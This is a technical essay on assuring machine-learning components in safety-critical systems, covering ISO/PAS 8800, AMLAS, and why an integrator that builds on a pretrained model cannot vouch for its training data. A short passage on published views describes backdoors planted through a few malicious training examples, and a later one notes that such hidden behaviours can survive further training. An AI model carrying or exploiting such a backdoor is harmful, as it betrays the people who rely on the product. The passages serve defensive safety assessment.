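| Work product | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Dataset lifecycle | The planned steps, and what would send the team back to an earlier one |
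| Dataset requirements specification | A link from each requirement to an AI safety requirement, and the countermeasures |
| Evidence from each phase of the lifecycle | Collection logs, labelling records and results of checks |
| Evidence from the dataset safety analyses | The insufficiencies, their root causes and their possible effects on safety |
| Input space definition | The conditions the model has to handle, and the format of its inputs |
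| AI safety requirements | Measurable targets, with a justification for each |
| Known insufficiencies of the AI system | The part of the input space that each one affects |
| Verification and validation reports | Test results for the AI system, alone and as part of the vehicle |

Traceability should let the assessor follow these documents in both directions, for example from a requirement on animal detection to the data that support it, and from a batch of night-time images to the safety requirement that made them necessary.

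### Differences from AMLAS

An annex to a 2024 ISO draft gives an example argument for supervised learning that uses the same assurance claim points as AMLAS, so a company could probably reuse much of an AMLAS safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800 is worded more strictly than AMLAS, however. AMLAS is guidance, so a team that departs from it can try to justify the departure in its argument. A company that ignores a "shall" in ISO/PAS 8800 cannot properly claim to conform. But most of these requirements are to carry out an activity, such as a safety analysis, and two companies can do that with very different degrees of care.

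ISO/PAS 8800 is also more explicit than AMLAS about the safety analysis of datasets. Under AMLAS, a team checks its data against the data requirements and justifies any gaps. If the requirements omit moose, this check will not reveal the omission, and the team has to rely on the experts who reviewed the requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the developer to analyse the datasets for hazards, and Abbaspour and colleagues would apply this analysis to the requirements themselves.

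Finally, according to Hawkins, the developer has to tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space. In the road-sign example, tests with artificial haze show that the chosen model keeps its required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. If the car could meet thicker fog, the vehicle's engineers would need to know, so they could make it slow down or hand control to the driver. This makes it possible to use an imperfect model, provided that someone has found out where it fails.

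### Where the risk targets come from

Before a developer can derive dataset requirements, it needs to know how well the AI component has to perform. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The paper presents SIFAD, a framework developed for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road, and says the assumption does not hold for such a system.

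The difficulty is that the target for one component depends on the others. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three sensors that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. From these counts they estimate miss probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if exactly two sensors miss the pedestrian or if all three do. Provided that the sensors fail independently, adding up these cases gives

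$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3 + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

A car with a single camera would be as safe as the three-sensor car only if its camera missed no more than about one pedestrian in 90,000. That target is roughly 100 times stricter than the one for the camera in the three-sensor car, and checking it would take roughly 100 times as much evidence. If fog affected all the sensors at once, the calculation would overstate the three-sensor car's safety.

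ISO deliberately left hazard and risk analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800, stating that they belong to vehicle-level standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues reply that ISO 21448 recommends breaking down the risk target but is vague about how. They accept that the problem largely disappears when a driver is watching the road, because the driver can deal with most remaining failures.

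A mistake at this stage carries over to the data, no matter how good the traceability is. In the hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the software to judge correctly whether the car is on a suitable road at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, the first requirement would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second allows only one. The example is only a proof of concept, but a developer who collected just enough test data to check the first requirement would have far too little to check the second.

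### The revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It had planned to split the specification into parts, but on 16 March it abandoned a planned second PAS part. It is now working on a series of full International Standards instead. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. ISO's usual timetables of 18 to 36 months would put publication in 2028 or 2029.

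Part 2 will contain the safety lifecycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology. ISO intends later parts to refine them for particular methods, such as machine learning, so the detailed rules on datasets may not be in Part 2. A companion report may arrive sooner. The German standards body DIN's project entry, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, gives June 2026 as the start of work on it. For now, developers have to work from the 2024 text.

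## Which claims the integrator can no longer make

Almost every step on data in AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 requires the data, or at least good records of them. An integrator that starts from a pretrained model usually has neither for the pretraining data. Its problem comes down to a short argument:

1. A model's behaviour on safety-relevant inputs depends on the data that trained it.
2. Confidence in the model therefore requires evidence that those data were sufficient.
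3. To show that the data were sufficient, someone has to derive data requirements from the safety requirements and check the data against them.
4. The integrator did not set requirements for the pretraining data and cannot inspect them.
5. So the integrator cannot claim that the pretraining data were sufficient.

The conclusion is about what the integrator can support with evidence, and the data may still be excellent. A supplier with a large and varied collection may have more pictures of signs in fog than the road-sign team could ever take, but the integrator cannot show this.

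### How firm the premises are

Premise 1 is the hardest to dispute. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, treats training data as effectively the specification of a model, as AMLAS does. The data may specify the wrong thing. Adelard imagines a model that should find anomalies in X-rays but learns to recognise the name of a hospital printed on them, because most of the positive examples came from there. Someone looking through the images might notice the names, but someone with only the finished model might see good results until a different hospital used it.

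Premise 2 holds within AMLAS, where a data argument is compulsory, but "requires" may be too strong in general. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) says only that a compelling argument will be difficult to produce if a developer cannot adequately define where the data came from. That leaves some room for a developer with unusually good evidence of another kind.

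The argument for premise 3 is that data encode requirements only implicitly. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, nobody can review those requirements directly, so the developer has to argue separately that the dataset suits the task. Hawkins and colleagues add that leaving requirements implicit is appealing but causes serious difficulty with rare events such as accidents, where developers still need something concrete to build and test against.

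Adelard expects that showing the requirements on training data to be enough to meet the requirements above them, as premise 3 demands, will be "challenging, if not impossible". If that is right, even a team that took every photograph itself can make the claim only in part, so an integrator who cannot see the data loses less than if that team could make the claim in full.

The proposals for getting round the problem differ in which premise they attack:

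- Fine-tuning on data that the integrator chose is an attack on premise 1, because the behaviour that matters for safety may then depend mainly on the new data.
- Validation testing is an attack on premise 2, because good enough test results might justify confidence whatever the data were.
- Rules for reused components are an attack on premise 3, because they allow other grounds for trust, such as a record of safe use.
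- Evidence from the supplier is an attack on premise 4.
- System designs that rely less on the model leave the whole argument standing and reduce the amount of confidence in the model that the product needs.

The second of these also has support from outside machine learning in cars. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see AI safety cases generally moving from justifying a system's design to justifying its behaviour.

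### Five checks on data that nobody can open

Suppose the road-sign team replaces the truck model with a general vision model. The supplier trained it on several hundred million images and publishes nothing about them. The team still collects its own images for fine-tuning and testing, and can run all five checks on those. It then tries the same checks on the supplier's images.

| Check in the road-sign example | What the team needs | Result for the pretraining data |
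|---|---|---|
| Compare the cameras | Specifications of the cameras that took the images | Fails, unless the supplier names the cameras |
| Remove signs that do not apply in the UK | The images, before training | Fails even if the supplier helps, because training is over |
| Sample the labels | Some of the images with their labels | Fails, unless the supplier allows a random sample |
| Count the classes | A list of the labels | Fails, unless the supplier provides the counts |
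| Tabulate the weather | The images, or a record of the conditions in each | Fails, and the supplier may have no such record either |

Comparing cameras is the easiest check to do without seeing the training data. Paterson and colleagues compared the performance and resolution of two cameras, which requires only their data sheets. If the training images came from a general collection, though, the result would probably be discouraging, because the images would come from thousands of different cameras, most of them unlike the one on the car.

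To remove foreign signs from the training data, the team would have to find the images and then delete them. If the supplier opened its data, the team could find them, but deleting them after training would not change the model unless the supplier retrained it. It is also debatable whether the team should delete them, because the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that training a detector of British signs on signs from other countries as well could make it more robust. If the team kept them, it would want to know, for example, whether any foreign sign looks like a British one but has a different meaning, and it would still need to look at the images to find out.

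Checking a sample of the labels would need little help from the supplier. If 1% of the bounding boxes were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 at random and finding no mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that checked 300 boxes and found them all correct could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. The team would have to draw the sample itself, since a supplier could pick its best work. But there may be no boxes to check, because many general vision models learn from pictures paired with captions, and a caption does not give the position of a stop sign.

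A supplier could also share class counts without revealing any images. Paterson and colleagues describe finding the shortage of wildlife signs from the dataset's metadata. Class counts can show such a shortage only if the supplier used suitable classes, and in a general dataset every sign might be labelled "sign" or not labelled at all.

The weather table is the item the integrator is least likely to be able to provide, because someone has to label each image with its level of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage. A supplier with hundreds of millions of images would have to use another model for this, and then someone would have to check that model.

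Even with a fully cooperative supplier, the integrator could not correct the data before training, as the original team did. That team's checks found foreign signs, too few wildlife signs and too little heavy rain, and the team changed the data each time. An integrator that learned of the same faults after receiving the model could reject it, fine-tune it or keep the car off the road in heavy rain.

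### What is left of the data argument

The top claim of the AMLAS data argument, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. On any natural reading, this includes the pretraining data. Whether the integrator can still make each claim beneath G3.1 depends on whose data the claim is about.

| Claim | The integrator's own data | The supplier's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
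| G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient | Can argue from expert review | Lost, because nobody wrote requirements for this product |
| G3.4: relevance | Can check | Weak, because it depends on the supplier's description |
| G3.5: completeness | Can check, and justify the gaps | Lost |
| G3.6: accuracy | Can check | Lost without a sample |
| G3.7: balance | Can check | Lost without class counts |
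| G3.3: the data satisfy the data requirements | Can argue from the four checks | Lost |

The integrator could honestly narrow G3.1 to say that the data used to *fine-tune* and verify the model are sufficient, and the middle column would support this claim. But a careful reviewer would point out that it leaves out most of the data that shaped the model, and ask why those data do not matter.

The integrator also loses some claims outside the data stage. Stage 4 of AMLAS takes a log of the developers' decisions as the evidence that the development process was appropriate, and the integrator has such a log only for its own fine-tuning. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects a developer to show that data preparation software, such as a tool that fills in missing values, introduced no errors, and to keep the raw data in case someone needs them. Adelard would place the training data under configuration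 control, because any change to them, even to their order, can significantly affect the model. An integrator cannot tell whether two releases of a pretrained model came from the same data. It also cannot rule out that the supplier trained the model on some of the integrator's verification examples.

If the supplier hosts the model, the integrator may not know which model its claims are about. Lee and colleagues warn that a third party can update a model without notice, so the product owner cannot freeze the configuration it assured.

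Without seeing the pretraining data, the integrator can still analyse the hazards of its product, derive ML safety requirements from them, test the model against those requirements and monitor it in use.

### Derivation, access and scale

Premise 4 combines two facts, and a third often gets mixed in with them. It helps to give them names:

- *Derivation*: nobody collected the data to meet the product's requirements.
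- *Access*: the integrator cannot inspect the data.
- *Scale*: the data are too large and mixed to assess, even for someone who can open them.

A typical closed language model has all three deficits, which is probably why people run them together. Lee and colleagues, for instance, describe modern AI systems as "trained on massive, uncurated data", which covers derivation and scale in one phrase. But the remedies are different. Publishing the data would fix access and nothing else. A contract that obliged the supplier to follow the integrator's data requirements would fix derivation. Four cases show how the deficits come apart:

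| Case | Derivation deficit | Access deficit | Scale deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model with fully public training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secret data, collected to the integrator's specification | No | Yes | No |
| Two healthcare manufacturers with their own data | Yes | No | Probably not |

**Fully public data.** Suppose an integrator wants a language model to read weather warnings in a ship's voyage planner, and picks a fully open model like Ai2's Olmo 3. The supplier never considered ships, but this may not matter, because the integrator can write a requirement now and check whether the data meet it, regardless of why they were collected. Access to the data therefore makes the derivation deficit much less serious.

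Setting the requirement remains difficult because nobody has a method for working out how many gale warnings a language model's training data must contain, among trillions of tokens, before a ship can rely on the model. The scale of the data also makes it hard to check. A search for gale warnings might return 100,000 passages, and someone would have to judge whether they were accurate and varied enough. Random sampling works for common faults, like the wrong boxes above, but not for rare content. If one document in ten million is a marine warning, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a one in a thousand chance of including any. The integrator could support the claim that the data contain certain things, but could hardly show that the data are complete.

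**Secret data collected to a specification.** The integrator writes DR1 to DR5 itself, and a supplier collects 52,000 road-sign images to match but refuses to show them to anyone. The integrator can argue G3.2 in full because it wrote the requirements and can trace each one to a safety requirement. The supplier can run all five checks before training, fix any problems it finds and hand over the results. The integrator then has to decide whether to believe the supplier, a familiar problem with bought-in parts. An independent auditor could help by inspecting the images in confidence.

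The one serious weakness of this arrangement is that the supplier will check for what the integrator asked for, and if the requirements omit something, nobody on the integrator's side will be looking through the images to notice. Even so, for a narrow task like detecting road signs, the integrator is better placed than it would be with a huge public dataset that wasn't collected for the purpose.

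**Data in hand but no requirements.** The last row of the table comes from an evaluation of AMLAS for the health service in England. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers and compared their practice with all six AMLAS stages. One manufacturer's model acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other manufacturer's model picks out patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, so that the company's staff can coach them.

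Both manufacturers obtained their data from partner healthcare organisations and divided them in the usual way, with the second training on 75% and holding back 25%. Neither had set safety requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy or balance of the data, and both judged safety largely from performance figures. Laher and colleagues point out that hospital data can miss people who do not attend, and they conclude that the manufacturers would have to change how they think about data to comply with AMLAS. They also say that the manufacturers may have had good data techniques of their own, and that departing from AMLAS does not breach any regulation.

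So a company can have a derivation deficit without being an integrator. But these two manufacturers could write the requirements, count their patients by age or ethnic group, and ask another hospital for data on the patients they lacked, though the second manufacturer warned that additional data for verification could be difficult to obtain. An integrator cannot even count the patients, because it cannot see the training data.

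Laher and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is small. It relies on self-reports from two companies. Employees of two health technology companies helped write it, as did Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote AMLAS. It is reasonable evidence that competent manufacturers sometimes skip this step, but it doesn't show how many do.

### The objection that AMLAS already accepts reused data

An experienced user of AMLAS might reply that teams often reuse data. Hawkins and colleagues permit this if the team records its reasons. Under Note 16 of their guidance, a team using data from a system that is close but not identical to the final one should explain why the data are still valid. Under Note 17, a team using existing data sources should write down how those sources transfer to the new setting and state any assumptions about their relevance.

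Nobody collected such data to meet the new product's requirements, so deriving data from those requirements cannot be essential. This suggests that an integrator could write a rationale for a pretrained model too. The integrator might argue that the supplier used such an enormous range of images that they must have included roads in all kinds of weather.

The objection is right about derivation, as the voyage planner also suggests. But the rationales in the guidance identify limitations in the data, while the integrator's rationale lists none, because nobody on its side has seen the images. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that the pedestrian videos, which come from a public dataset called JAAD, show a narrow range of crossings. That observation protects people because the team then knows what to worry about, and a team can make it only by examining the videos or a reliable account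 of them.

Hawkins and colleagues are also stricter about reuse than the two notes suggest. They say that even if a reused dataset comes with documentation of how it was labelled, the team may need to check further that the labels are good enough for the new use. The notes are only clarifications. The word "shall" marks requirements, and the instruction that a team shall check its datasets against the data requirements has no exception for reused ones.

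This reply is weaker for rationales that depend mostly on knowing how people gathered the data. In one example, an experimental version of a car records the video, and the team assumes that its different handling does not affect the images used to predict the distance to the car in front. In another, a team that uses data from US hospitals for a UK system should explain how the populations, policies and equipment differ. Someone who knew the cars or the hospitals well could write much of this without seeing the data. A supplier that described its sources in detail could therefore help an integrator argue for relevance, but it would need to provide more than that for completeness, accuracy and balance.

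The objector could also point to the truck model. Paterson and colleagues treat reusing its weights as a design decision in Stage 4, which the team justifies in the development log, and they do not mention checking the truck's images. An integrator could likewise fill in the data argument with its own images, log the pretrained model as a design choice and end up with paperwork that looks complete.

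The truck example is a poor precedent for an integrator using a general model from an unfamiliar supplier. The justification for the truck model is a claim about the relevance of data, but it appears in a part of the safety case that does not call for relevance results. The team in the example may well know the truck and its cameras, whereas the integrator would be making the same claim without evidence. The example is also a poor precedent for large general-purpose models because they are not the main concern of AMLAS.

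### Published views of the gap

Other safety specialists have noticed the problem, but they tend to cover it in a few sentences. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects any assurance argument to discuss the nature of a pretrained network, including whether it might contain a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. An attacker can create one by adding a small number of malicious examples to the training data. Outside data can also contain innocent mistakes, for instance if two organisations use "speed" to mean different things. The Club suggests checksums, which confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released. An integrator can also use a checksum on a model's weights, but the result won't show what was in the training data.

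Hu and Prakash (2024) are more concerned with hidden bias. In *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, they write that undiscovered bias in open datasets and pretrained models can be a significant challenge for safety assurance. They put the integrity of data sources first in their list of considerations for a safety-specific development process, but they mainly propose a way to test the finished model. The tester shows it a realistic artificial scene, then versions that contain only selected objects under different weather and lighting, and compares the results. This could expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image, such as the hospital name in Adelard's example, as long as the tester thinks to vary that part. Hu and Prakash work for SiMa.ai, which sponsored the paper, and they report no results from the method.

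Adelard discusses pretrained models in the most detail. It observes that most commercial uses of machine learning start from a pretrained model, and that many such models lack provenance for their code, their training data or both. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard thinks a pretrained model may still meet this standard in many applications, particularly lower-hazard ones where building an equivalent model from scratch would take disproportionate effort. It adds the condition that enough detail about the training data should be available to show that they are relevant to the application.

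Adelard asks for less here than it does for AI in general, where it wants a justification that the quantity and quality of the training data are adequate across the whole range of inputs, including accident conditions and the failure of other components. For pretrained models it mentions only relevance, which is the property an integrator has the best chance of establishing from documents. The condition is therefore realistic but rather weak, and Adelard does not say how much detail would be enough. If a supplier stated that its vision model learned from road scenes in 30 countries, that would help to show relevance, but the integrator still would not know whether any of those scenes included a half-hidden stop sign in fog.

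## Arguing from fine-tuning data

An integrator that fine-tunes a model can defend at least the fine-tuning data, because it collected those data itself. The simplest way to repair the data argument is to apply the data requirements only to them. The integrator then treats the pretrained weights as a starting point and claims that the fine-tuning data determine how the model behaves in the operational design domain.

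A team that trains from scratch usually starts from random weights, and nobody asks it for a data argument about them because they contain no information about roads or signs. Pretrained weights contain a great deal of such information, which is why people use them. The integrator therefore has to show that whatever the supplier's training left in the weights no longer matters for safety.

### The key premise

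For a road-sign detector built on a general vision model, the argument would look like this:

- F1: The data behind the detector are sufficient for it to meet its ML safety requirements in the operational design domain.
  - Context: the exact version of the pretrained model, and the settings used for fine-tuning.
  - Strategy: argue over the data that the integrator chose.
    - F2: The data requirements DR1 to DR5 are sufficient. Solution: the record of an expert review.
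    - F3: The fine-tuning, internal test and verification data satisfy DR1 to DR5. Solution: the results of the five checks.
    - **F4 (key premise): Within the operational design domain, the fine-tuning data determine the detector's safety-relevant behaviour.** Solution: none yet.

The integrator can support F2 and F3 in the usual way. It can leave out the pretraining data only if F4 holds, and without evidence for F4 it would have to mark that claim with a hollow diamond.

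"Determine" needs a definition before anyone can test F4. One option is to imagine swapping the supplier. Let *A*(θ₀, *D*) be the model that results from fine-tuning the starting weights θ₀ on the dataset *D*. F4 then says that for any two reasonable sets of starting weights, θ₀ and θ₀′,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \text{ODD}}\big[A(\theta_0, D)\ \text{and}\ A(\theta_0', D)\ \text{differ on}\ x\ \text{in a way that affects safety}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

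Here *x* is a scene from the operational design domain and ε is a tolerance derived from the safety requirements. SR1 allows the detector to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames, so an ε of 1% might be acceptable. A function that may fail only once in a million hours would need a far smaller ε.

This is a demanding claim, and an integrator might prefer one that is much easier to believe, that the pretraining data do affect the detector but never enough to break a safety requirement. However, the evidence for that claim would be tests of the finished detector, so the integrator would be arguing mainly from test results, with the fine-tuning data as supporting evidence.

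### What fine-tuning can leave unchanged

A very small model shows how F4 can fail. Suppose a detector calculates a score from two features:

$$\text{score} = w_s s + w_f f$$

The feature *s* is 1 if the image contains a stop sign and 0 if not, and *f* is 1 if there is fog and 0 if not. The detector reports a sign if the score is above 0.5. The supplier's training left *w_f* at −0.6, perhaps because few of the foggy training images had a labelled sign.

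The integrator now fine-tunes the detector on clear-weather images, with the correct answer *y* equal to 1 for a sign and 0 otherwise. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the average squared error, which for the fog weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_f} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{score}_i - y_i)\,f_i = 0$$

because *f* is 0 in every image. Training therefore moves *w_s* to 1 and leaves *w_f* at −0.6. In clear weather the detector gives a sign a score of 1 and reports it. In fog the score is 0.4, and the detector misses the sign. If another supplier's training had left *w_f* at 0, the same fine-tuning would have produced a detector that works in fog. Both detectors would get every one of the integrator's images right.

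A real network uses many of the same weights for clear and foggy images, so fine-tuning on clear images also changes its answers on foggy ones, for better or worse. But the integrator's data contain nothing to correct those answers if they are wrong.

F4 is therefore most plausible for conditions that appear often in the fine-tuning data and least plausible for conditions that are missing from it. In the road-sign dataset, at least 30% of the listed combinations of conditions have no image of a given sign. A detector trained from scratch on the same images would have the same gaps in its training data, but a pretrained model's behavior in those gaps may depend on images that the integrator has never seen.

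### The truck weights

The reuse of an autonomous truck's weights in the road-sign example relies on a small version of this argument. Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins give the same reasoning, in three steps:

1. The truck is a different vehicle, but the driving scenes are similar.
2. The truck's weights are therefore close to the ones the car needs.
3. Training will therefore be faster, without compromising the safety requirements.

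Paterson and colleagues write that they "believe" the scenes are similar, while Hawkins states it as a fact. Neither describes a measurement of the similarity. Both are illustrating a process, and Hawkins notes that the example does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so neither should be read as a considered position on pretrained models. However, other teams may well copy the wording into real safety cases.

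Similar scenes are a good reason to expect faster training, but a much weaker reason to expect safety. A truck's cameras may sit higher than a car's, and long-distance trucks spend most of their time on motorways, where stop signs are rare. If the truck's developers labelled vehicles and pedestrians but not signs, their training also taught the network to treat signs as background, as with the unlabelled moose. Thousands of labelled stop signs would probably correct this in ordinary conditions, but it is harder to be confident about a half-hidden sign in fog, for which there are few or no examples.

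Step 2 also weakens F4. If the truck's weights are already close to the final ones, fine-tuning changes them only a little, and the finished detector still depends heavily on the truck's data. This isn't conclusive, because small changes in weights can sometimes have large effects on behaviour. But generally, the better the truck's weights suit the car, the harder it is to argue that the truck's data can be ignored.

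The AMLAS guidance already asks for more than the example provides. Hawkins and colleagues require the development log to justify every key decision and to explain how it affects the model's performance or robustness. For the truck weights, a fuller entry would state:

- where, when and in what weather the truck's cameras filmed;
- which objects the labellers marked;
- how the fine-tuned detector compares, condition by condition, with one trained from scratch on the same road-sign images.

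A team that had downloaded a general vision model could provide only the last of these.

### SMIRK, the wildfire detector and the AI Clinician

The three example cases that the University of York lists for AMLAS give an integrator little to copy.

SMIRK, the emergency braking system, avoids the problem. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues report that they trained their pedestrian detector "without any pre-trained weights". They trained a standard design, YOLOv5s, which has about 7.5 million weights, for ten passes through roughly 110,000 images from their simulator, which also supplied the labels. They therefore know the origin of every image that influenced the detector.

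This was practical because SMIRK's operational design domain is so small. A company that could simulate its whole domain this well would have less need for a pretrained model. Most integrators use one because they can't collect enough examples of their own.

The wildfire detector also seems to have been trained from scratch. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) describe adapting U-Net, a standard network that classifies every pixel of an image. They cut the satellite pictures from 128 pixels a side to 48 and shrank the network's layers to match. Their account of creating the model covers the network, loss function, training algorithm and learning rate, but doesn't mention pretrained weights. Weights trained on ordinary photographs might not have suited the task anyway, because the detector uses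 one blue and two infrared bands.

Their data argument is more useful to an integrator than their choice of weights, because it is candid about what was wrong with the data:

- The labelled images all come from South America in 2018, while the first area of use is Oregon.
- Nobody had corrected the labels by hand.
- Intense heat in towns may carry a false "fire" label.

They responded by choosing areas of South America with temperate rainforest like Oregon's and adding unlabelled images of Oregon to the internal tests. A supplier's data could easily have similar flaws. An integrator relying on F4 would not look for them and would have no particular reason to test its detector on hot roofs.

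The AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, is trained by reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Paterson and colleagues write in their summary that the difficult part was working with clinicians to define unsafe treatments. They do not discuss inherited weights.

Practice outside these cases can be much looser. The Johner Institute, which advises medical-device manufacturers, has found clients using pretrained models without addressing that fact, and sometimes without validating the models at all. It regards the part of a pretrained model that a manufacturer leaves unmodified as software of unknown provenance. On that view, if a manufacturer fine-tunes only the last layers, most of the network is still of unknown provenance, however good the fine-tuning data are. St John Lynch et al., who also write about medical devices, ask how much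 additional data and training a manufacturer should use when it fine-tunes. An integrator would need to know this to support F4, but there is no agreed answer.

### Transfer Assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2023) study a closely related problem, in which developers retrain their own model after it has gone into use. They explain that retraining can invalidate the model's safety case, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the development data will affect the model. Under current practice, the developers would have to repeat the whole of AMLAS. Picardi and colleagues want the effort to be proportionate to the change.

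They take the idea from *transfer learning*, in which a developer reuses a trained network and can keep large parts of it fixed while retraining the rest. In *transfer assurance*, the team would similarly keep parts of the safety case and reassess the others:

1. The team develops the model under AMLAS and writes a full safety case. It uses the assumptions in the safety case to design monitors, which raise an alarm if one of the assumptions stops being true.
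2. After an alarm, or when a developer wants to improve the model, experts judge which parts of the safety case the change affects. They choose a way of retraining that limits the damage.
3. The team retrains the model, repeats only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and updates the safety case and the monitors.

For example, the team might discover a new subclass of object that the model has to recognise. It would collect a small set of new images, relabel some old ones and justify both. It might not need any new assurance work on the rest of the old data or the fixed parts of the network.

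The team can leave the old data alone in step 3 only because it examined them in step 1. An integrator with a general pretrained model starts at step 3 and has no earlier safety case to reuse parts of.

The monitors depend on step 1 too. Picardi and colleagues describe a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case records this, so the team knows it needs a monitor to detect non-adult voices. An integrator that did not know whose voices the supplier had used would have to guess which monitors to build. It might think of children but miss regional accents or the effect of face masks.

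The method is unfinished even for a model with a full safety case. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that developers train in increments, and they leave this to future work. The truck would be a good test case for such a strategy. If its developers had written an AMLAS safety case and shared it, the car's team could compare the two sets of data requirements and concentrate on the differences.

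### Rare failures that remain after fine-tuning

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) provides direct evidence on F4 for language models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, to write more secure code, then measured how often it still wrote the insecure version.

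In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, the model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. The secure completion uses a function that always takes the same time. A plain equality test is insecure because its running time can reveal how much of a guess is correct. Two thousand completions typically contain no insecure ones, before or after fine-tuning, so the researchers needed a few hundred thousand to measure the two failure rates and confirm that fine-tuning had lowered the rate.

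Their method, ALE, gets a similar answer from far fewer labelled completions. It starts from the pretrained model *M* and the fine-tuned model *N*, and combines their probabilities for each next token *u* after the text *h*:

$$\log p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \log p_M(u \mid h) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u \mid h) - \log p_N(u \mid h)\big] - \log Z_\alpha(h)$$

The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the pretrained one. A positive α moves even further from the fine-tuned model, so it exaggerates whatever fine-tuning suppressed. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions in the main example were insecure. ALE also uses the failures in that one batch to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolates back to α = −1.

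In 37 of 41 measurements, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. On longer pieces of code, the worst underestimate was off by a factor of about eight, which would matter in a safety case.

The direct counts are more important for F4 than the method. For the longer tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues compared an earlier and a later point in the same fine-tuning. These are four of the five tasks:

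| Security weakness | Failure rate at the earlier point | Failure rate at the later point |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 1 in 34 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Weak encryption | 1 in 140 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Predictable starting value for encryption | 1 in 260 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Faulty check of a digital signature | 1 in 71 | 1 in 910 |

The fine-tuning taught the secure version, so the insecure code most likely reflects habits from the model's earlier training. An integrator could have checked every fine-tuning example, found no insecure code and still have had a model that sometimes wrote it. If the product completed 10,000 such functions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 11,000 would mean nearly one insecure function a day. The results are compatible with F4 for three of the four tasks if ε is one in a thousand, but for none of them if ε is one in a million.

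The results for the fifth task, loading data from an untrusted file, are more encouraging. Reichherzer and colleagues found 13 failures in 150,000 completions at two late points. In all 13, the model used the safe method to load the file and only failed to handle an error message. The original insecure habit did not appear, even though the fine-tuning for this task used only 64 examples.

These results support only limited conclusions. The fine-tuning was very light, using small add-on sets of weights (*adapters*) and, in the longer tasks, at most ten training steps. The failure rates were still falling at the last measurement, so more training might have reduced them further. All of the results come from one model and short pieces of code.

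The rates also describe chance variation in the answers to a fixed request, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A road-sign detector normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so its remaining failures would occur on particular scenes, which ALE would not find.

An integrator with downloadable weights could use ALE on its own language model, since it has both the pretrained and the fine-tuned version. The integrator would first have to specify the failure and write a program that recognises it. ALE can therefore measure how well fine-tuning has suppressed a failure the integrator already knows about, but it won't uncover others.

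### Biases and robustness from pretraining

Earlier experiments on images support the same doubts about F4. *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on both artificial biases and biases already present in standard datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A bias in the pretrained model could survive fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning data were explicitly free of it. F4 rules out this case, in which F3 is true but the model still behaves badly because of data that the integrator didn't choose. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in models and found that some survive later training.

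Good properties can come from the pretraining data as well. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, performs unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches of objects that most models know only from photographs. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, also from 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible explanations and found that the main cause was the diversity of the training data. The other four, including the size of the training set and the use of captions, contributed little or nothing. If a detector built on such a model works in fog that the integrator never photographed, the supplier's data are probably much of the reason.

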